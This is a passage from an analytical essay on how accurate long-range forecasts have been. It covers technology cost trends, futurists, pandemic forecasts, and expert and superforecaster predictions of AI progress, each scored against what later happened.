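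Muehlhauser weighed these audits in Open Philanthropy's 2019 review. He was not convinced by the random baseline that Fye and colleagues had used, and he commissioned a follow-up from one of them, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. It was to check at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which produced some strange verdicts:

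- A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972.
- A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, a small miss, but Mullins counted it as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985.
- Some forecasts said that something would not happen, such as fusion becoming a significant source of energy by 2000. These have no date of first occurrence, yet many received a timing error of zero.

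Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. Even precise forecasts were sometimes hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed on the actual number, and one counted people from age 15. He also found that few of the old exercises gave forecasters much reason to be accurate, since hardly any had a plan to check the forecasts.

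Muehlhauser's review also covers a 2018 audit by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who assessed forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead. He says the audit shares many of these limitations, and he concluded that he could learn little from past exercises about whether long-range forecasting works. He wrote this before the 2024 study by Tetlock and colleagues, which has the stated probabilities and baselines that the technology audits lack.

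### Two verdicts on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view of such records in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The research group Arb scored predictions for him by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction, and rated how difficult each prediction was. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

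| | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hit rate, leaving out unclear cases | Hit rate, "difficult" predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov's predictions impressed Karnofsky. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. Karnofsky found Clarke's predictions solid and Heinlein's poor, and called the group's record mediocre but not hopeless.

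The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, much more harshly. Among the futurists whose predictions were clear enough to score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames shallow knowledge of the subjects, reliance on one or two big ideas and the assumption that exponential growth would continue. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

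Kurzweil is the only person whom Luu and Karnofsky both discuss. An admirer counted 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", which gives 86%. Luu checked that list and arrived at 7%. Karnofsky relied on two other assessments, which covered predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Among those for 2009, about as many came out "true or weakly true" as "false or weakly false", but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Luu objects that a "weakly true" prediction is false as written.

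Much of this disagreement comes from vague wording. Strict scorers count vague or partly correct predictions as misses, while generous scorers count them as hits. The gap can be large even for careful forecasters. Luu scored the predictions that software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004 at 4.5 out of 9 as written, but between 7 and 8 out of 9 if getting the general direction right was enough.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Arb's scorers had to guess, decades later and knowing what had happened, how surprising each prediction would have seemed at the time. Predictions rated difficult should come true less often than easy ones, but for Asimov and Clarke they came true slightly more often than the rest. The numbers are small, but a scorer may well find a 1964 remark about phone screens especially far-sighted because it came true. Most of the writers' predictions also had no date, so Arb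 generally used the same author's average lead time.

People also remember successful predictions better than failed ones. Luu points out that a futurist with 4% accuracy who makes 500 predictions will have 20 successes to advertise, and few people will look up the other 480. Karnofsky and Luu both tried to avoid this bias by choosing people without looking at their records first. But Luu chose the accurate forecasters in the same essay, such as Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, from memory.

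Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what these records mean for AI. Karnofsky thinks that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would justify taking seriously the possibility that AI could transform the world this century. He adds that recent AI forecasts involve work, including surveys of hundreds of researchers and training in calibration, that goes far beyond a novelist's passing remarks. Luu replies that recent long-range analyses use much the same methods as the futurists and add probabilities afterwards.

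Luu attributes accurate forecasts to deep knowledge of the subject. That fits Tetlock's proliferation experts but not his border experts, and it fits poorly with the longest record of technology forecasts. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

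## Statistical models against expert judgement

A statistical model's forecast is a number with a date attached, so scoring it takes none of the guesswork that Arb, Luu and Mullins often needed to interpret old technology forecasts. Researchers can also work out what a model would have forecast in 1980, which nobody can do for a person who has lived through the years since. In this method, called hindcasting, they fit the model to data up to a past date, forecast the years that followed, and compare the forecasts with what happened. By moving the starting date forward a year at a time, they can score thousands of long-range forecasts without waiting for any outcome.

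A language model tested on past questions may have learned the answers in training, which cannot happen with a trend fitted to ten numbers. But the researcher still knows how things turned out, and can accidentally favour the trend when choosing which data to test it on.

### How fast a trend forecast loses accuracy

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, vinyl chloride and Japanese beer. Costs like these tend to fall by a fairly steady percentage each year, as they have for computer chips under Moore's law. Farmer and Lafond therefore worked with the logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. Their model is a random walk with drift:

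y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock with mean zero and variance K². The forecast for T years ahead is the latest log cost plus T times the average yearly change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, so the costs in between don't affect the forecast.

Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage makes a technology 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year rises too. The more common method, drawing a line through all the past points, treats the shortage as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

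Part of the forecast error comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. One arrives each year and they add up, so after T years they contribute a variance of T × K². The rest comes from misjudging the drift, which is an average of only m noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by T, which multiplies its variance by T². Adding the two parts gives

error variance = K² × (T + T²/m)

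The table shows the variance of a forecast made ten years ahead, in units of K².

| Past yearly changes (m) | From new shocks | From the misjudged trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In a ten-year forecast, most of the error comes from misjudging the trend if there are five years of data, and from unforeseeable shocks if there are 20. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast horizon equals the number of years of data. Solar modules, for example, had yearly shocks of about 15%, so one standard deviation of error at ten years is a factor of about 2.3 with five years of data and 1.8 with 20.

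These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. In practice she has to estimate it from the same few points, and a short calm stretch can make a technology look much steadier than it is. Measured against the estimated noise, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the 30 to 60 but the 15 only to about 17. With three past changes or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite.

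Real shocks are also correlated from one year to the next. To match the errors in their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that 63% of one year's surprise carries over into the next year's change. By their approximate formula, this carryover raises the variance in the table by a further 70% to 80%.

Farmer and Lafond fitted the model to only five past changes at a time, which gave 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. After the adjustment for runs, the errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts. Because they chose the 63% to fit these same errors, the overall size of the errors does not test the model independently. Estimates for the individual technologies averaged only about 25%. The growth of the errors with lead time is better evidence, since a single number could easily have failed to fit all 20 lead times. The errors also shrank roughly as predicted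 when they used up to 16 past changes, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the series were long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies is a more serious limitation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Nobody forecasting from an early date could have made that selection. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about technologies that keep improving, but weak evidence about a young technology whose costs might fail to fall, as those of nuclear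 power did. Also, 39 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept were chemicals or metals.

Farmer and Lafond also used 33 past price changes to forecast the price of solar modules. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at least as high as the 2013 price. An expert could have given the same probability, but would not have had thousands of scored forecasts made by the same rule to support it.

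### Energy costs, where models and experts missed in the same direction

Comparing models with experts requires technologies that have both past expert forecasts and records of later costs. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found six. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an EU research summary, lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of possible costs as well as a central estimate. The models extrapolated past costs, either over time or by Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The researchers compared all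 the forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecast date.

The models' median forecasts were closer to the 2019 cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, should contain the actual cost 90% of the time, and they contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The experts were therefore more overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 are still generally narrower than the models'.

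However, both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre that took part. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change in the energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. A trend fitted to earlier data could not include that change, and experts did not foresee enough of it.

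Checking six technologies in a single year also provides less evidence than six independent tests would, because the same policies and markets made several of them cheaper at once. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts on most technologies.

The choice between Wright's law and a simple time trend matters much less than the choice between a model and an expert. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it only slightly outperformed a time trend, and that when one was badly wrong, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction. Hindcasts also tend to make Wright's law look more accurate than it would be in a real forecast.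 Way and colleagues, for example, used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

A more complicated model can do far worse than a trend. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast solar power systems would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams using large models of energy and the economy. The average projected fall in cost was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall, compared with an actual fall of 80%.

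The energy models used to project solar costs contained a good deal of human judgement. To stop cheap solar power from spreading implausibly fast in their simulations, the teams limited its growth rate and set minimum costs. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. The teams call their results projections, not forecasts, but governments plan with them. A forecast that applied Wright's law alone in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost.

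*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind power specialists. Their median forecast was that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm, and by 35% to 41% by 2050. They were more optimistic than the wider literature, in which the median forecast was a fall of 11% by 2030, according to Berkeley Lab, the US government laboratory behind the survey.

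Even so, the specialists were too pessimistic. When Berkeley Lab repeated the survey with 140 experts, they expected future costs to be half of what the earlier survey had predicted (Berkeley Lab, 2021). Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* calls the recent fall in onshore wind costs a historical anomaly. Over five years, costs had fallen by 35% to 46% for each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate.

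The experts did not extrapolate that pace. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports their new forecast for 2050, which implies declines of roughly 1.5% to 2.2% a year, compared with about 1.2% to 1.5% in the 2015 forecast. In effect, they treated the recent fall as permanent and expected costs to decline only a little faster from there than the 2015 forecast had implied. A random walk with a long memory would have given the same kind of forecast.

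It was probably sensible not to rely only on the last few years of data. In the random-walk formula, a forecast 30 years ahead has a variance of 210 units if it uses the last five years of data and 60 if it uses the last 30. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, reported moderate cost increases in solar and onshore wind projects and cancellations of offshore wind projects in Britain and the United States. It blamed the cancellations partly on rigid faith in particular cost forecasts.

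Batteries got cheaper much faster than experts expected. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends a learning curve instead, in which cost falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. This gives $27 for 2050. Going from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings. At the recent growth rate of 60% a year, four doublings would take about six years, so the forecast for 2050 depends heavily on when growth slows, which can't be predicted from past costs.

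### Social scientists against three simple baselines

Most of these energy technologies had been getting cheaper for decades. Measures of public opinion and mood have much weaker trends, and specialists might be expected to forecast them better than a formula does. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested this on 12 monthly US series covering life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several measures of racial and gender bias. Teams received 39 months of past data. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months, and in November 120 teams forecast the last six of those months using newer data.

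The organisers compared the social scientists' forecasts with three baselines: the average of past values, a random walk, and a straight line fitted to part of the record. In the first tournament the social scientists did significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 series, a measure of stereotypes about women and careers. In the second they did so on five.

Beating all three baselines is a strict test, because nobody knows beforehand which will do best. The scientists did better than the average of the three on three series in the first tournament and seven in the second. They still had some clear failures, such as political polarisation in the second tournament, where the straight line had about half their error.

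Members of the public did about as well as the scientists overall. The organisers gave 802 of them the same data, and the scientists were significantly more accurate on only four series. About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition without statistical modelling, and their forecasts in the first tournament were no better than the public's. Teams that used past data beat the public. Simpler statistical methods were more accurate than complex ones. Teams that had published research on the topic or entered earlier forecasting tournaments were slightly more accurate, but a team's confidence in its forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

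Errors shrank as lead time grew, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers measured each error as a multiple of the average error of a one-month no-change forecast on the historical data. In the first tournament, errors averaged 3.2 in the first six months and 2.6 in the last six. Many of the series had jumped when the pandemic began and then moved back towards their old levels, so forecasts that stayed close to the last pre-pandemic figures did worst at first. Having newer data helped more than forecasting closer to the outcome. Among teams that entered both tournaments, errors for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.5 to 2.0 once they had seen six months of the pandemic. Teams that revised an old forecast did no better than new teams.

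This result comes from one unusual year, and most of the scientists had probably never made a scored forecast before. It is still a good reason to compare any panel of experts, including the one in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with a simple baseline.

### The first months of COVID-19

In the same pandemic, forecasters also had to predict the spread of the disease itself with almost no record to extrapolate. A few weeks of data are especially unhelpful when growth is exponential. Cases multiply about 1,000-fold in a month if they double every three days, but only about 180-fold if they double every four. Patchy testing made it hard to tell those rates apart.

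Early epidemiological models of Covid-19 also depended on an assumption about how people would behave. The best known, published by Imperial College London in March 2020, estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if governments did nothing and people carried on as normal. Neither condition held, so the estimate cannot be scored against the actual number of deaths.

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to forecast four figures on the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. Everyone also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

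The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, even when compared with only the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. But the experts still greatly underestimated the pandemic. Both groups were overconfident. On average, only 1.8 of an expert's four ranges contained the outcome, compared with the three expected under good calibration.

*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey made a month earlier, also found that experts were more accurate than other people. British health workers underestimated the pandemic's scale and duration, but people in other jobs underestimated them by more. Expertise helped on this subject, as it did with Tetlock's proliferation questions, but the experts' ranges were still too narrow.

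Combining experts' forecasts can widen those ranges. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease 13 times between February and May 2020, when few computer models were making public forecasts. They took the plain average of the experts' probability distributions. If one expert is almost sure of 50,000 deaths and another of 200,000, the averaged distribution puts half its weight near each figure, so their disagreement remains as uncertainty in the forecast. Pushing the average towards certainty, as the Good Judgment Project did, would have been risky here because the experts tended to err in the same direction.

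These specialists built models for a living, so their answers came partly from models they had not published. The surveys are best seen as a way to use that knowledge before there was enough data to fit and test a model in public.

Once there was enough data, models overtook people on some quantities but not others. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared their short-term forecasts, one of influenza in the United States, one of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland, and one of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom. In all three, people tended to forecast cases better than the models did. For COVID-19 deaths, combined model forecasts were better than combined human forecasts. Restricting the human forecasts to those from self-declared experts changed neither result.

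A likely reason is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can predict most of the next two weeks' deaths from infections that laboratories have already counted. New cases depend on things not yet in the data, such as a lockdown announced yesterday or a holiday next week, which people can take into account. The evidence therefore gives no single date when models overtook people. It also covers lead times of weeks, and none of the three studies compared models with people on forecasts of the pandemic's size a year ahead.

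### What a trend model needs

A trend model needs a quantity measured the same way for years. Farmer and Lafond point out that even prices may not meet this requirement. Televisions have improved so much that a price from 1960 and a price from today are not for the same product. There is no such quantity for border changes or nuclear tests, so the nearest thing to a model is a base rate.

The record also has to be long compared with the lead time. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so monthly figures over five years give no better estimate of a series' long-run trend than yearly figures do, though they show more clearly how noisy it is. A series only a few years long, such as METR's record of the length of task that AI models can complete, therefore supports forecasts only a few years ahead.

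The hardest condition to check is that the process stays the same. Solar power got cheaper faster than its past trend, and the social series departed from their trends when the pandemic began. A forecaster can look for past breaks in the trend and widen the forecast range accordingly, but a short record may not contain any.

With young technologies, even the form of the model is uncertain. *The structure of technological learning* shows that equally defensible learning models of electrolysers can give very different costs at the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one design or region also makes the others cheaper. Suppose 10 gigawatts of electrolysers are installed, 1 of them of a new design, and the industry adds 7 more of that design. The new design's capacity doubles three times, while the industry's total grows by 70%. At a learning rate of 20%, meaning that cost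 falls 20% with each doubling, the new design's forecast cost falls 49% if only experience with that design counts and 16% if experience with all designs counts equally.

When there is no usable record, experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then project its cost from the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The result is promising, but the test was easy because anyone rating solar modules today already knows how cheap they became.

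## Expert surveys and superforecaster panels on AI progress

For most of its history, AI had no data series like the price of solar modules, so anyone who wanted a date for human-level machines had to ask the people trying to build them. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists about this roughly a dozen times since 2009. We still don't know when such machines will arrive, and nobody paid the respondents for accuracy. But the surveys also asked about narrower tasks, some of which AI has since done. Since 2021, groups of forecasters have also made predictions about AI that researchers have been able to score.

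### What AI researchers expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A longer series began with a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues repeated most of it in 2022 and 2023 with people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They define high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them.

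Researchers' combined forecast for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI hardly changed for six years. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate team's 2019 survey also produced 2060. The same team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecast of 2047 from 2,778 responses in October 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

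Expected dates for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compares with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. It is hard to see how the expected date for the end point could move 13 years earlier while the dates for most of the steps towards it barely moved.

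Part of the answer is how the organisers calculate the date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Averaging can also make the date sensitive to small changes in opinion. Suppose half the respondents are certain of 2030 and half are certain of 2100. The average then stays at 50% between those years, so one person changing sides can move the date by 70 years. Real opinions are less polarised, but they were spread widely enough in both surveys for a modest shift in views to move the date by years.

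### How wording moved the answers by decades

For the timing questions, the organisers gave a random half of their respondents probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years, and gave the other half periods (usually 10, 20 and 50 years) and asked for the probabilities. The table shows how long the 2023 respondents thought it would take to reach a 50% probability.

| What they were asked about | Years to a 50% chance |
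|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents supply the years | 17 |
| All tasks, respondents supply the probabilities | 34 |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 |
| Progress so far in their own area, extrapolated to human level | 19 |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 |

The well-known date of 2047 therefore comes from combining two versions of the question, one giving 2040 and the other 2057. A list that ends at 50 years may lead people to think 50 years is a reasonable span to consider, but Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

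The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is stranger. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, yet respondents put the second 69 years after the first. The wording and order of the questions also differed. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers. Thinking through real jobs may have made respondents more cautious. A forecast that moves by seven decades when the question is rephrased can't carry much information about the date.

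Survey forecasts also vary with who responds. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

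Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had already raised doubts about such dates in 2012, when they audited 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and about a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away. Three of the five forecasts in the table fall in that range, while the 2016 and 2022 forecasts are longer, at 45 and 38 years.

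### Checking the dated milestones

The forecasts for narrower tasks can already be partly checked. In 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI has reached the two programming milestones on time or early.

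The mathematical forecasts were far too late. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). More than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054, some 28 years too late for a result that was 21 months away.

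An early arrival doesn't by itself refute a 50% date, since half of all events should happen before their 50% dates. But if the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance over 27 years implies only a 7% chance in the first three, and a 50% chance over 22 years implies 9%. The miss is slightly worse than the dates suggest, because respondents were estimating when a well-funded laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to, which may have been up to a year before anyone saw the result.

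These examples are also the ones that happened early, which is the bias Lehmann described. Robots have not taken over the wiring of new houses, which respondents put 17 years away, and that forecast may still prove right or wrong. "Research and write a high-quality ML paper" (19 years) is hard to score because people disagree about what counts as high quality. Two large misses in mathematics don't show how accurate the forecasts were overall. A fair test would add up the probabilities that respondents gave to all 39 tasks for the end of 2026 and compare the total with the number AI can now do.

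### Short contests on AI benchmarks

The first scored forecasts of AI were about benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare their models. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% that month.

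Forecasters again expected too little progress in a second contest, for 2023. Steinhardt's own forecasts were much better. The actual MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The actual score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, was 86.4%, which fell at his 66th percentile. These are only two results from one forecaster, but he works in the field and had seen the first contest's forecasts fall short, and either may have helped.

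### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered many more questions over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The best-known results are estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which nobody can score yet.

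By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of the four main AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
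| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question asked for the year of the first AI gold, so it could be scored in 2025 only because AI won gold so early. The three benchmark questions had dates fixed in advance, so they would have been scored whatever the result. Experts underestimated progress on those three, and superforecasters underestimated it by much more.

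Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. That weakens the case that their better AI forecasts came from knowing more about AI, because general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern. Such optimism may also have helped Kahn and Wiener with their computing forecasts in 1967.

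Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants in the tournament did no better than a no-change forecast or a simple continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. Still, participants spent months debating one another, and a trend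 line would have been about as accurate on these questions. The social scientists who forecast the pandemic year had similar trouble beating their baselines.

The institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views of long-term risk were all close to zero.

### A threshold that AI had already crossed

In a 2025 study of AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity and biology when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts said after 2030. Before publishing the study, the institute tested current models with the testing organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level.

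Forecasters missed the olympiad medal three years ahead, but here the lead time was close to nothing, and the experts misjudged what existing systems could do, or very nearly do. Forecasts usually start from an estimate of the present, so this kind of error carries over into them. The experts' field was biology, not AI, and people who don't test the newest models can easily be a year or more out of date. The same experts had said that an AI at this level would raise the risk of a man-made epidemic, so their conditional forecast now applied to the present.

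Repeating the questions often, and telling people the latest measurements, ought to reduce such errors.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, does both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a median and a range, with written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

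The panellists still disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expresses. A panel median can therefore look like a consensus when few panellists hold that view.

Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts to predict how panellists would describe the state of AI in 2030, and the institute later reworded the result as the share of panellists expected to choose "rapid". That share can be far from the probability of rapid progress. An expert certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even if they saw no chance that most of the panel would.

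Three of the panel's forecasts of AI ability have already resolved or nearly resolved. FrontierMath is a set of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend days on, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

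| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |

The FrontierMath outcome comes from Todd, who is on the panel. The programming result is less impressive than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, but a reader pointed out in a comment that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. With only 15 problems, each extra one solved adds almost seven percentage points.

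The METR forecast is the clearest of the three. Panellists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and knew that the best model then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the growth that the median panellist expected over eight months had come less than three weeks after the survey opened.

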